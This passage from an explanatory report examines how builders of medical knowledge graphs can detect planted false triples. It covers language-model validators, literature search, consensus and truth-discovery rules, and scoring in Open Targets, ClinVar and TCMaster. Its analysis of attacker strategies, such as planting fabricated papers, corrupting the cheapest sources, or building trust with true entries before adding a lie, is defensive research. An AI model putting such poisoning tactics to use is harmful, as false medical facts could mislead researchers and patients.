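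Software that detects AI-written text would not solve the problem. Many honest researchers use language models to improve their English, and a fraudster can write a false abstract by hand. Yang and colleagues add that a useful detector must account for how much a paper would change the conclusions drawn from the graph, which a test of writing style can't do.

No published study appears to have repeated the test with a newer model. Today's models know more medicine and would probably notice more impossible doses, unsuitable patients and inconsistent numbers, but they would also write better fakes, so the 78.2% could have moved in either direction. If an abstract reports a sensible trial with believable results, any model would need evidence from outside the text to discover that the trial never took place.

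*GraphMERT* (2025) used a newer model, GPT-5 Thinking, to check for ordinary errors in triples about diabetes from two graphs. One graph came from the paper's own extraction system and the other from Qwen3-32B, an open language model. For each of seven search terms, such as "metformin", GPT-5 answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each of 100 random triples per graph was valid. The paper's own system had more triples rated valid for every term.

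Most of the faults that *GraphMERT* lists are clumsy. Its own system left some objects incomplete or vague and sometimes overstated a cause, while Qwen3-32B's mistakes included reversed relations. A competent attacker would avoid these faults because a planted triple has to be clear to be useful. The comparison shows that language models can help clean up a graph, but it did not test them on deliberately false triples.

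Another option is to have several models vote. Das and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 3 to check the triples from their cancer reports, and accepted a triple if at least two of the three validated it. Suppose each model wrongly accepts 10% of false triples. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two accept the same false triple is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

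If all three make exactly the same mistakes, it stays at 10% and the extra models add nothing.

The real figure probably lies in between. Das and colleagues found that Gemini's and Grok's accuracy rose and fell together across the 40 reports, with a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o's correlations with the other two were about 0.7. Some reports may have been harder for all three models, so these correlations don't prove that the models accepted the same false triples. But models trained on similar text are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and a well-written fake could get past all three for the same reason.

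The study does not make clear how accurate the voting was. One comparison puts GPT-4o's factual accuracy at 85–92%, while another puts it at only 11.7% for entities and 18.0% for attributes. There was no expert-made list of correct triples to check against. Gemini also helped validate triples it had extracted itself.

This method has a more basic problem as a defense against poisoning, because the models mainly checked whether the source text or a standard medical vocabulary supported each triple. That check is suited to cases where software has misread a report or made something up. But if a planted paper states that drug X treats disease Y, the triple accurately records the paper's claim, so all three models would probably accept it.

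*Harnessing Diverse Perspectives* gives its models the triples that lead to and from each entity as extra context. A model might then detect that drug X's known effects are unrelated to disease Y. A new or obscure drug, however, may have few other triples.

### Checking against the rest of the literature

A program can search for other papers instead of relying on a single one. *OptimusKG*, by Vittor, Noori and colleagues, reports the largest test of this approach on a medical graph among those discussed here. The paper describes a graph of about 190,000 entities and 21.8 million links. For the test, the team used PaperQA3, an AI agent that searches more than 150 million papers and patents and summarises the evidence for a claim.

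The researchers picked 100 entities of each of ten types, such as drugs, genes and diseases, and sampled up to ten of each entity's links in the graph, for a total of 4,708. For comparison, they made 1,000 false links by pairing each chosen entity with one it had no link to. PaperQA3 then rated the evidence for every link on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Evidence found | Share of the graph's links |
|---|---|
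| None | 30.0% |
| Weak (1–2 papers) | 12.2% |
| Moderate (3–4 papers) | 17.6% |
| Strong (5–6 papers) | 10.9% |
| Very strong (more than 6 papers, or substantial experimental evidence) | 29.3% |

PaperQA3 found support for 70.0% of the graph's links and no support for 83.4% of the false ones. It rated the evidence as very strong for only 1.4% of the false links. A few of the supposedly false links with support may be true, because the graph doesn't contain every medical fact.

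This is a useful way to assess the quality of a whole graph, but it would remove far too much if used to filter single triples, because deleting every unsupported link would remove 30% of the graph. Vittor and colleagues think many of these links are correct but come from laboratory data that nobody has yet discussed in a paper. Almost half of the unsupported links recorded which genes are active in which parts of the body, 14% linked genes to diseases, and 8% were interactions between drugs.

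The 83.4% figure also overstates how well the method would work against poisoning. The researchers made the false links at random, and nobody had written papers to support them. An attacker who poisons the graph by planting a paper has already put evidence for the false claim into the literature. If PaperQA3's collection includes that paper, the search may find it and count it as support.

A builder could require at least three supporting papers for each link. This would reject a claim that rested on a single fake paper, but judging by the sample, it would also reject about 42% of the graph's existing links. An attacker could get around the rule by writing two more papers. Honest scientists could also supply them by citing the first one, as some did with the invented disease bixonimania.

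The sample may also have missed the entities that are easiest to poison. Vittor and colleagues excluded the most connected 10% of entities of each type, and also the least connected 10% because those had too few links to evaluate. Rare drugs and diseases often have few links, and there is less genuine literature about them for a search to find.

A search would work better if it looked for independent evidence, not just more papers. Two trials by unconnected teams are stronger evidence than six papers that cite the same trial. PaperQA3's scale depends mainly on the number of supporting papers, but the agent also explains its ratings and gives references, so a curator could check whether the papers are independent. A system could also require agreement between separate databases, though someone would still need to check whether those databases got their information from the same source.

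### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms if very few triples are poisoned. Suppose a graph has 1,000,000 triples, of which 100 are poisoned and the rest are true. A detector that finds 90% of the poisoned triples and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones would flag 90 poisoned triples and 49,995 true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
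| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| True | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| Total | 50,085 | 949,915 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags 50,085 triples, but only 90 of them (0.18%) are poisoned. A curator who spent five minutes on each flag would need more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, and the ten poisoned triples the detector missed would still be in the graph. Deleting all the flagged triples without review would be quicker, but it would remove about 555 true facts for every false one.

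In general, the share of flags that are correct is

πd ÷ [πd + (1 − π)a]

where π is the share of triples that are poisoned, d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate. When π is tiny, the result depends mostly on a. For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%, or one true triple in 11,000. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would add only ten correct flags.

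The same detector would look excellent on a graph with many ordinary errors. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* cites an estimate that only 74% of the triples in NELL, a graph built automatically from web pages, are correct. If 26% of a million triples were wrong, the detector would flag 271,000, and 86% of those flags would be right. A developer who tested it on such a graph, or on an equal mixture of true and false triples, could easily overestimate how well it would work when poisoned triples are rare.

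In a realistic test, no method described here has error rates nearly as low as the example's. If PaperQA3 were used in the same way on the same million triples, it would flag about 300,000 true triples along with 83 false ones. The figure of 83 applies only if the attacker has left no supporting papers for PaperQA3 to find.

Combining detectors would help if they made different mistakes. If a second detector with the same error rates checked the 50,085 flagged triples, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would leave 81 poisoned triples and about 2,500 true ones. A third such detector would leave about 73 poisoned triples and 125 true ones, a short enough list for one person to check in a few days. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because almost any detector would flag certain true triples.

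### Why new discoveries look like poison

New discoveries are the clearest case of true facts that can look false. In 1999, doctors reported that thalidomide, a drug notorious for causing birth defects, helped some patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The report was right, and thalidomide became a standard treatment. But little in a medical graph from the year before would have suggested this use. The new triple would have had few supporting papers and might have scored poorly against the rest of the graph, much like a false claim from a planted paper.

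Strict filtering is especially harmful in drug repurposing, because a filter that removes surprising facts will tend to leave researchers with what they already know. The problem is worst for rare diseases, where the first report of a treatment may be the only one for years.

Instead of accepting or deleting a suspicious triple, a builder could mark it as unconfirmed and leave it out of rankings until someone has checked it. If the triple is true, this does less harm than deleting it, though patients may still wait longer for a real treatment. The curator also needs good provenance records to find the paper and its authors.

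Checking triples when they are about to affect a decision, instead of searching the whole graph for poison, would also help. Suppose a researcher has a list of ten candidate drugs for disease Y, and one is there because of a planted paper. A detector with the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate would produce an average of 0.9 correct flags and 0.45 false ones. Two flags in three would be correct, compared with one in 557 for the whole graph. This assumes the detector finds 90% of planted claims, but GPT-4 caught only about 22% of the fake papers in the Scorpius test.

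## Why does agreement among trusted databases make poisoning harder?

A graph builder can use a consensus rule, which admits a triple only if at least k of n chosen databases support it. For example, the graph might accept (drug X, treats, disease Y) only if at least two of five databases list it. Planting this claim in just one of them would not be enough to get it into the graph. Unlike the detectors described so far, the rule doesn't depend on the false claim looking odd.

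### Three premises

The argument for requiring trusted databases to agree assumes that an attacker controls only a few of the sources. In the Scorpius experiment, one planted abstract was enough to create a link. If the builders had also required a drug database to list the link, the abstract alone would not have created it. The same applies to indirect attacks, such as the false link between pregabalin and elastin.

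The argument also depends on trusted sources making errors independently, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake more likely in another. Far more false claims than true ones can be made about a drug, so two teams of curators working separately will seldom record the same false triple by accident.

Finally, a consensus rule works only if true facts appear in several of the sources. Any general drug database should list metformin as a treatment for type 2 diabetes. Databases in specialised fields overlap less, sometimes on purpose. *Curating the innate immunity interactome* notes that several protein interaction databases coordinate their work to avoid duplication, so a consensus rule would throw out much of what they contain.

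If all three premises hold, a triple that passes the rule is probably true, because the attacker can't get a false triple into k sources, honest mistakes seldom coincide, and most true facts still pass.

### How often do honest mistakes coincide?

Suppose each of five independent databases holds a given false triple with probability p. The chance that at least k of them hold it is

P = Σ C(5, j) pʲ (1 − p)⁵⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 5

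where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j databases out of five. The table uses p = 0.02 for a false triple. For a true one it uses 0.5, meaning that each database lists half of all true facts.

| Databases required | False triples admitted | True triples kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 97% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 81% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 50% |

Requiring a second database to agree cuts the number of false triples by a factor of 25 and loses about a sixth of the true ones. Requiring a third cuts the false triples by a further factor of about 50, but leaves only half of the original true triples. For most purposes, requiring two databases to agree would be the better choice.

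*Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2015) gives a formula that shows why the second source matters so much. Let r be the chance that a source lists a given true triple and q the chance that it lists a given false one. Each independent source that lists the triple multiplies the odds that it is true by r/q, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − q). With the numbers above, each listing multiplies the odds by 25 and each absence roughly halves them. If the odds start even, they end up at about 1.7 to 1 for a triple in only one of the five databases, 83 to 1 for a triple in two, and about 4,000 to 1 for a triple in three.

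A missing entry is only weak evidence that a fact is false, because databases are incomplete. The formula also implies that a source should not count at all if an attacker can write whatever they like into it, because q is then close to 1 for the triple they choose. The source's support for that triple is no evidence that it is true, however accurate the other entries are.

Pochampally and colleagues tested the simple counting rule on three real collections of triples: one about books, one about restaurants and one extracted from sentences on the web. Requiring more sources to agree made the accepted triples more accurate but also excluded more of the true ones, as in the example.

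### Are the assumed error rates realistic?

If true and false candidates are equally common, the probabilities in the example imply that 3.8% of each database's entries are false. Measured error rates are roughly similar. In *Curation accuracy of model organism databases*, Keseler, Skrzypek and colleagues (2014) had biologists compare 633 facts from two curated databases, one on the bacterium *E. coli* and one on the yeast *Candida*, with the papers cited for them. Ten facts, or 1.58%, had no support in the cited paper. The paper also cites an earlier study of protein-interaction databases that found an average error rate of 3.8%.

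These checks measure how faithfully curators copy facts out of papers, so a fact copied correctly from a fraudulent paper would count as correct. The errors were also unlikely to recur elsewhere. In one case, a curator missed a figure and relied on a confusingly worded summary instead.

The papers themselves may still be wrong, since single reports often are, even without an attacker. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links that had been studied at least three times, only six held up consistently. The paper's main result is that replication makes a finding more likely to be true.

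Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested this on claims that are already close to triples. From a curated toxicology database, they took 51,292 claims that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity and compared them with the results of a large programme of automated experiments. For effects that held across different experimental conditions, the table shows how much more often the experiments confirmed a claim than chance would predict.

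| Support in the literature | Confirmed more often than chance by |
|---|---|
| Low (a single paper) | 19.0% |
| Moderate | 16.2% |
| High (3.3 papers on average) | 34.5% |
| Very high (6.9 papers on average) | 45.5% |

Well-supported claims did better, although the last figure has a wide margin of error, from 21.8% to 74.2%. Claims with moderate support did no better than those from a single paper, so a little extra agreement may help less than the five-database example suggests.

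Claims were also more likely to be confirmed when their support came from separate teams, even though separate teams agreed less often. Papers with authors in common reported the same direction of effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. So scientists who work together evidently agree partly for reasons other than being right.

The study compared papers rather than databases. Some of the pattern may also come from true claims attracting more follow-up work. Even the first paper agreed with the experiments 72% of the time for claims that eventually gained high support, compared with 60% for claims that never got a second paper.

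In *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) looked for the same pattern on a much larger scale. At Google, they used 12 extraction programs to collect 1.6 billion triples from more than a billion web pages, and checked them against Freebase. In general, the more pages or programs a triple came from, the more likely it was to be true. But accuracy fell sharply when the number of programs rose from eight to nine, mainly because some programs tended to make the same mistakes. It also fell for triples found on around 1,000 pages, because one program had made the same error on many of them.

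In a sample of 25 false triples, only one came from a false statement on the page, and the rest were extraction errors. Someone who builds a medical knowledge graph by running the same extraction software over five collections of papers could therefore get the same error from all five, even though the texts are separate sources.

### The cost of planting a triple

In the example, the chance that three particular databases all hold the same false triple by accident is 0.02³, or one in 125,000. But an attacker who can write to all three can put the same false triple in each, so their low error rates offer no protection. A better measure of safety against an attacker is how hard it is to get a false triple into the graph.

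Under a k-of-n rule, the attacker will choose the k sources that are cheapest to corrupt. If the costs in increasing order are c₁, c₂ and so on, the total is

C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

Suppose poisoning the five sources takes 1, 2, 50, 80 and 100 units of effort. The two easiest might be an open website and a preprint server. The others might be curated databases, where the attacker would have to get a fabricated paper past peer reviewers and then a curator.

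| Sources required | Cost if all five count | Cost if only the last three count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 3 | 130 |
| 3 | 53 | 230 |

If all five sources vote and only two must agree (k = 2), an attack costs just 3 units, because the attacker can poison the two weakest. Leaving those two out raises the cost to 130 units with the same k. Adding a source never makes an attack more expensive if k stays the same, and adding one that is cheap to poison can make the attack far cheaper. This is why the vote is restricted to trusted databases.

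The restriction excludes more true facts. If each database still lists half of all true facts, a two-of-three rule keeps only 50% of them, compared with 81% for two of five. A three-of-five rule also keeps 50%, and it admits only 0.008% of false triples through honest mistakes, about 15 times fewer than the 0.12% that two of three admits. But two of three makes poisoning harder, raising the attacker's cost from 53 to 130. A builder choosing between these two rules therefore has to decide whether honest mistakes or attacks are the more serious problem.

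All these numbers are invented, and a real builder would struggle to measure how hard a database is to corrupt. But the builder can often rank the sources by difficulty, which is enough to decide which ones to leave out. The sum also assumes that the attacker has to corrupt each source separately. If two databases would both accept the same fabricated paper, that one paper gives the attacker two votes.

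### Do results from distributed computing apply?

Computer scientists have long studied how a group of machines can reach agreement when some are faulty and may send false messages. In the standard version of the problem, the machines exchange unsigned messages, and n machines can tolerate f faulty ones only if n is at least 3f + 1, so tolerating one faulty machine requires at least four in total.

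This bound doesn't apply to a medical graph, because a graph builder reads every database directly and decides alone. The bound arises when machines have to agree on one answer and a faulty machine can send different messages to different machines.

The builder admits a triple only if at least k of the n trusted databases list it. If an attacker controls at most f databases, setting k to f + 1 guarantees that at least one uncorrupted database supports every triple in the graph. To also admit every fact that all the uncorrupted databases list, the builder needs at least k uncorrupted databases, so n must be at least 2f + 1. Protecting against one corrupted database therefore takes three databases, with at least two agreeing on each triple.

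Even this smaller guarantee is weaker for databases, because the theory assumes that machines that haven't been compromised behave correctly. A database that hasn't been poisoned can still contain the same false triple by mistake, and it will rarely list every true one.

### Counting mentions instead of sources

Many builders raise their confidence in a triple each time another paper repeats it. This looks like a consensus rule but gives much less protection. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MedKGent*, describe a graph of about three million triples that a language model extracted from ten million PubMed abstracts. When an abstract supplies a triple that the graph already holds, the software updates the triple's confidence score:

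s = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − s′)

The s on the right is the old score, and s′ is the score of the new mention. If the old score is 0.7 and the new mention scores 0.9, the updated score is 0.97. This is the iKraph formula applied to one abstract at a time, and it never lowers the score.

MedKGent discards mentions that score below 0.6. If an attacker plants five abstracts that state the same false triple and barely pass, the triple's confidence rises from 0.6 after the first abstract to 0.99 after the fifth. Under a consensus rule that treats PubMed as one source, the abstracts would count as one vote, however many the attacker planted.

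The attacker might need fewer than five. To score a mention, the software runs the language model 50 times on the same abstract and records the share of runs that produce the triple. A clearly worded lie could therefore score close to 1 on the first attempt, as with iKraph. Two experts each rated more than 86% of a sample of triples as valid, but they checked the triples only against the abstracts they came from.

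Results from Danchev and colleagues suggest that repetition is still useful evidence when authors are honest and independent. The MedKGent team stores the PubMed number of every supporting abstract, so users could group the mentions by research team and count each team once. That would make the attack harder, though an attacker could invent more teams.

### Estimating how far to trust each source

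A plain consensus rule gives every chosen source one vote, even if some are much more accurate than others. Truth discovery, also called data fusion, gives accurate sources more weight. This is difficult because the software must determine which facts are true to measure a source's accuracy, but it uses the sources' accuracy to determine which facts are true.

*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) describes software that jointly estimates each source's accuracy and the probability that each claim is true. The software first gives every source the same accuracy and uses this to calculate the probability of each claim. It then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the accuracies settle.

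In one example, three sources list the employers of five computer scientists. For four of the five, at least two sources agree. The first source is in the majority all four times, the second three times and the third twice. The sources give three different employers for the fifth scientist, Michael Carey, so a simple vote is tied. Truth discovery correctly chooses the first source's answer because that source was in the majority most often for the other four.

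The weights come from probability theory. Take the simplest case, in which a claim is either true or false and every source takes a side. A source with accuracy A is right with probability A and wrong with probability 1 − A, so its support multiplies the odds by A/(1 − A). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives each source a weight of

w = ln(A / (1 − A))

A source that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. It takes eight of the weaker sources to outweigh the strong one, since seven add up to 2.84 and eight add up to 3.24. A source that is right half of the time has a weight of zero, because it is no better than chance.

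Truth discovery helps against an attacker who controls a fixed number of poor sources, but much less against one who can create new ones. At one unit each, eight weak websites would cost 8 units, less than the 50 needed to corrupt even the cheapest curated database in the earlier example. Truth discovery therefore still needs a limit on which sources can take part.

The protection shrinks further when a question has many possible wrong answers, as with the dose of a drug. If there are m wrong values, the weight becomes ln(mA / (1 − A)). With m = 100, which Dong and colleagues used in their test, the strong source has a weight of 7.55 and each weak one 5.01, so two weak sources that agree now outweigh the strong one. This makes sense for honest mistakes, because two careless sources would rarely pick the same wrong dose out of 100. But an attacker who controls both sources can enter the same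 wrong dose in each.

### Does truth discovery work better than voting?

Dong and colleagues tested their method on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for computer-science books, and checked the results for 100 of the books against their covers. Simple voting produced the right list for 71% of those 100. Weighting the bookstores by estimated accuracy raised this to 79%, and also discounting listings that seemed to be copied raised it to 87%. A vote among only the ten most widely copied bookstores was right for 58%, so the best-known databases may not be the most accurate.

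A drug can treat several diseases, whereas a book has only one correct author list. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (Kucuk, Paton and colleagues, 2026) calls the drug example the multi-truth case. Software that allowed only one answer would count a drug's second use as evidence against its first. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) avoids this by estimating two error rates for each source, one for false claims and one for omissions. This suits medical databases because a cautious one may contain almost no false triples but still omit many true ones.

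Kucuk and colleagues found that a language model resolved conflicts in data about books, films and flights better than this and other older methods. They didn't test it against planted false facts.

### Can an attacker exploit the weights?

An attacker could earn trust with true facts before adding a false one. Suppose a new database copies 999 true facts from public sources, which would take almost no effort, and adds one lie. Its accuracy is 99.9%, which gives it a weight of 6.9 in the simple true-or-false case. Two honest sources with 95% accuracy have a combined weight of only 5.9, so the lie would prevail even if both contradicted it.

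Most truth-discovery methods assume that errors are accidental, according to *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021). The researchers attacked two well-known methods that combine numerical estimates from crowd workers, such as ratings of how positive a document is. They added malicious workers with carefully chosen answers, which greatly increased the error of the combined estimates.

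Two proposed defences each substantially reduced the damage. One removes workers whose influence on the result seems suspicious. The other divides the workers into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. If five groups' averages for a drug's dose were 10, 10, 10, 12 and 100 mg, their mean would be 28.4 mg but their median would be 10 mg. This works as long as the attacker's workers affect fewer than half of the groups. This method would suit doses better than treatment links, which have no middle value.

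A large group of sources that share the same errors can mislead the software even if nobody is lying. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) used AI agents that answer multiple-choice questions as the sources. In a simulation with 13 independent agents, a standard truth-discovery method was right 99.2% of the time and a majority vote 97.8%. With 13 real agents on a general-knowledge test, the method scored only 50.0% and the majority vote 62.4%. Six of the agents ran on the same weak model, and the method treated their agreement as evidence of accuracy. An attacker who set up six agreeing databases might get false facts accepted in the same way.

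Checking some answers independently helps. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) notes that most methods start by assuming every source is equally accurate, and asks whether better starting values would improve the results. They did in the Google study, where Dong and colleagues started from accuracies measured against Freebase and raised a standard score for ranking true triples above false ones from 0.50 to 0.59. Berti-Equille used 20 questions with known answers to pick the best agent. Relying on that agent alone beat every method of combining answers on three of four tests.

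Someone building a medical knowledge graph could do something similar by having a pharmacist check a sample of entries from each database before setting its weight. This would expose a careless source but probably miss an attacker who plants very few false facts. If a database has one false entry among 1,000, a random check of 20 has a 2% chance of finding it. The builder would do better to first choose databases that are hard for outsiders to write to, and use estimated accuracy only to set the weights among those.

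## How do medical graphs weigh and combine their sources in practice?

Builders deal with uncertain triples in four main ways. They can accept everything and label it, give some types of source more weight, require sources to agree, or hold a triple until an expert reviews it. The table shows what would happen if the only support for (drug X, treats, disease Y) were one planted paper.

| Design | What happens to the planted triple | What would change this |
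|---|---|---|
| Accept and label | Enters at once, labelled as text-mined | A user filters out text-mined triples |
| Weight by source | Enters with a low score | A source with more weight supports it |
| Require agreement | Stays out | A second source supports it |
| Expert review | Waits in a queue | An expert approves or rejects it |

Real systems often combine several of these designs.

### Labels for how a triple was made

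Accepting everything works only if users can filter triples from different sources in the same way, so builders need standard labels. Many take theirs from the Biolink Model, a shared vocabulary for biomedical graphs. One required label, the knowledge level, describes the kind of claim a triple makes. For example, an assertion states something as fact, an entailment follows from other facts, and a prediction comes from a model. The documentation generally treats assertions as stronger than entailments, and entailments as stronger than predictions. But the level also describes how general a claim is, from the result of one data analysis to a broad statement of fact, so it isn't purely a ranking of reliability.

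Another label, the agent type, records who or what produced the triple. If software extracted it from a paper, the correct agent type in the Biolink Model is "text-mining agent", even though a person wrote the original sentence.

Suppose an attacker plants a fabricated paper, and software extracts the triple (drug X, treats, disease Y) from it. Users can exclude the triple by filtering out everything labeled as text-mined. But if a curator believes the paper and enters the same claim by hand, the triple is labeled as an expert's assertion and passes the filter. The labels only describe how the triple was created, so users can't tell from them that the paper was fabricated.

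Every Cure, a nonprofit that looks for new uses for existing drugs, turns the two labels into numbers. Its *KG Dashboard* (2025) defines an "epistemic score" as the average of these numbers across the whole graph, with a higher score meaning better provenance. In June 2025 the graph had 68.38 million links and a score of 0.29, and 46.30 million of the links had neither label. Every Cure's *Metrics* page lists a newer version with 81.15 million links and a score of 0.34, and only 3.54 million of those links have neither label.

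The share of links without labels fell from 68% to 4%. This drop matters more than the small rise in the score to anyone trying to trace a false triple. The score is an average, so it can help a builder compare releases of a graph or different sources, but it can't expose a single planted triple among 81 million.

Every Cure's *Knowledge Sources* page also shows how facts pass from their original databases through two other graphs, RTX-KG2 and ROBOKOP, into Every Cure's own. A builder can use this record to count a database's entry for a drug only once, even if it arrives through both graphs.

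Under the accept-and-label design, users must decide what is good enough. NCATS Translator's *SemMedDB Minimal Reference Ingest Guide (RIG)*, from an NIH programme that combines biomedical data, describes the relations text-mined from PubMed as suitable for generating hypotheses. A researcher screening thousands of drugs may well want these relations, but a chatbot for patients probably shouldn't use them. The chatbot will exclude them only if its developer knows about the labels and applies a filter.

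### Scores that limit repetition

Open Targets, a partnership that looks for genes worth targeting with drugs, weights its sources instead. Its platform scores links between genes and diseases, so the closest equivalent to the running example is a planted paper claiming that gene H promotes disease Y.

Open Targets has a separate scoring method for the evidence from each data source. To combine several pieces of evidence from one source, the platform sorts their scores from highest to lowest and calculates

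S = (s₁ + s₂/2² + s₃/3² + …) ÷ 1.644

where s₁ is the highest score, s₂ the second highest, and so on. The second piece of evidence counts for a quarter of its score and the third for a ninth. Dividing by 1.644, which is about the largest total possible, keeps the result between 0 and 1. The platform then multiplies each source's result by a weight and combines the sources with the same formula. By default, text-mined literature has a weight of 0.2 and most curated sources have a weight of 1.

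The table assumes that every piece of evidence gets the maximum score of 1 and that nothing else supports the link.

| Evidence for the link | Score within the source | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 text-mined paper | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| 10 text-mined papers | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 text-mined papers | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 1 record in a curated source | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Under the Open Targets method, a thousand planted papers would score only a third as much as one curated record, whereas under iKraph's formula ten abstracts at 0.3 each were enough to reach 0.97. The Open Targets method therefore protects much better against someone who can publish many papers. It is weaker against someone who can publish one convincing paper, because a curator who accepts the claim raises its score from 0.07 to at least 0.37.

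A low score also protects users from a false link only if better-supported links rank above it. Gene H would rank far down the list for breast cancer but could rank near the top for a rare disease that few people have studied.

STRING, a database of protein interactions, corrects for chance and then combines types of evidence with a formula much like iKraph's. This is less risky than applying the formula to individual papers, because there are only a few types of evidence. Planted papers would mainly raise the text-mining score, not the scores for laboratory experiments and curated databases.

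### Cleaning rules and confidence scores in TCMaster

*TCMaster* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph of traditional Chinese medicine that combines cleaning rules with scores for each type of source. Its roughly 221,000 entities and 723,000 links come from official drug references, collections of prescriptions, molecular databases, and texts from which a language model extracted facts.

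Triples have to pass seven cleaning rules before they enter the graph, covering badly formed identifiers, synonyms, missing fields, implausible numbers and the like. Only 724 of 5,095 triples about therapeutic categories passed. An audit of the language model's extractions found that the source text supported 91.2% of them before cleaning and 95.5% afterwards. But a well-made planted triple could pass both the rules and the audit.

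Each link then gets a confidence score, which usually depends on where it came from.

| Origin of the link | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Authoritative sources, such as experimentally supported molecular databases | 0.95 |
| Properties of herbs in official drug references | 0.90 |
| Curated collections of prescriptions | 0.85 |
| Extraction by a language model | 0.70 |
| Link prediction | 0.30–0.60 |

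Chen and colleagues gave the language model's extractions a score of only 0.70, despite the good audit result, because such models sometimes invent facts. They present the scores as a ranking of sources, not as the probability that a fact is true.

When an answer depends on a chain of links, the user chooses how to combine the links' scores. For example, a chain from drug X through gene G to disease Y might have a false first link extracted by a language model (0.70) and a true second link from a molecular database (0.95). Multiplying the scores gives 0.665, taking the lower one gives 0.70, and a weighted average that favours links near the start of the chain gives about 0.8. With a cutoff of 0.7, multiplication would exclude the chain and the other two methods would keep it. Chen and colleagues recommend multiplication where safety is critical.

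The scores are not fully consistent, though. If a molecular database supplied its own score for a link, the researchers kept that score instead of assigning 0.95. Those scores were typically between 0.10 and 0.45, so even a link with a high database score can rank below one extracted by a language model.

This probably explains an odd result in the team's tests of different cutoffs. With multiplication, a cutoff of 0.35 removed every path from a prescription to the proteins it might act on, but removed nothing from the other four types of query. The filter evidently excluded a whole kind of evidence, whether or not individual links were wrong.

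Chen and colleagues did not test their confidence scores against planted triples. They found that the graph raised a language model's accuracy on their clinical questions from 52.5% to 72.5%, but they ran that test with the confidence filter off, so it does not show whether the scores were useful.

### How ClinVar rewards agreement

ClinVar, the US archive of genetic variants, uses gold stars to show how much review a classification has had. Most classifications, such as whether an inherited variant causes a disease, use the following levels.

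| Stars | What the classification needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | A submission without the required documentation |
| 1 | One submitter who documents their criteria and provides evidence or a public contact, or several who disagree |
| 2 | Several such submitters who agree |
| 3 | Review by a recognised expert panel |
| 4 | A practice guideline |

In ClinVar, the planted triple would be something like (variant V, causes, disease Y). One documented submission would earn it one star, and a second submitter who agreed would raise it to two. ClinVar would publish the claim even without the second submission. A graph builder could require consensus by importing only classifications with at least two stars.

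That rule would have limits, because ClinVar does not validate the classifications or check whether submitters' criteria are appropriate. Two stars therefore mean that several submitters reached the same conclusion, perhaps from the same paper. The third star is harder to get, because a group has to apply to ClinVar for recognition as an expert panel.

An attacker could also use the system to cast doubt on a true claim. If a new documented submission contradicts a two-star classification, the rating falls to one star. A builder who imported only two-star classifications would then lose the true claim. A classification from an expert panel or a guideline isn't vulnerable to this, because it overrides any conflict among other submitters.

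When ClinVar rates the clinical impact of mutations in tumours, it drops its requirement that submitters agree, so two stars mean only that several submitters provided the required documentation. The same mutation can matter for treatment in one cancer and only for diagnosis in another, so submitters can give different answers without anyone being wrong. A graph builder who imported the stars without this distinction could mistake disagreement for consensus. Drug triples can have a similar problem, because drug X may work for one subtype of disease Y and not for another.

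### Waiting for an expert

Of the four designs, only expert review has someone with medical knowledge consider each uncertain claim, but experts have little time. According to *ClinGen Curation of ClinVar*, the ClinVar archive holds more than 4.7 million classified variants. Over 28,000 of them have medically significant conflicts, such as one laboratory calling a variant disease-causing and another calling it benign. Many conflicts come from outdated or inaccurate submissions. The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), which develops expert assessments of variants and genes, has started a project with ClinVar to review conflicting classifications.

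These conflicts affect only about 0.6% of the variants, but reviewing them at half an hour each would take 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person.

A review queue that contains only conflicting claims would also miss planted claims about pairs that no other source mentions. A builder would do better to start by reviewing new triples that come from only one source and would move a drug into the top ten.

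TCMaster lets an expert approve or reject a link, which changes the link's confidence score and marks it as verified by a user. Chen and colleagues report that the update takes about five milliseconds per link in large batches, so the expert's review takes far longer than the update.

### Comparing a new triple with earlier ones

Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues (2026), in *From Extraction to Governed Memory*, try to avoid this bottleneck by having language models do the reviewing. Their system, MAGG, divides the work among several AI agents. Some extract triples from a document, and another looks for supporting sentences and can compare each triple with up to 30 earlier ones. It then calculates a confidence score:

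c = b × m × e + a

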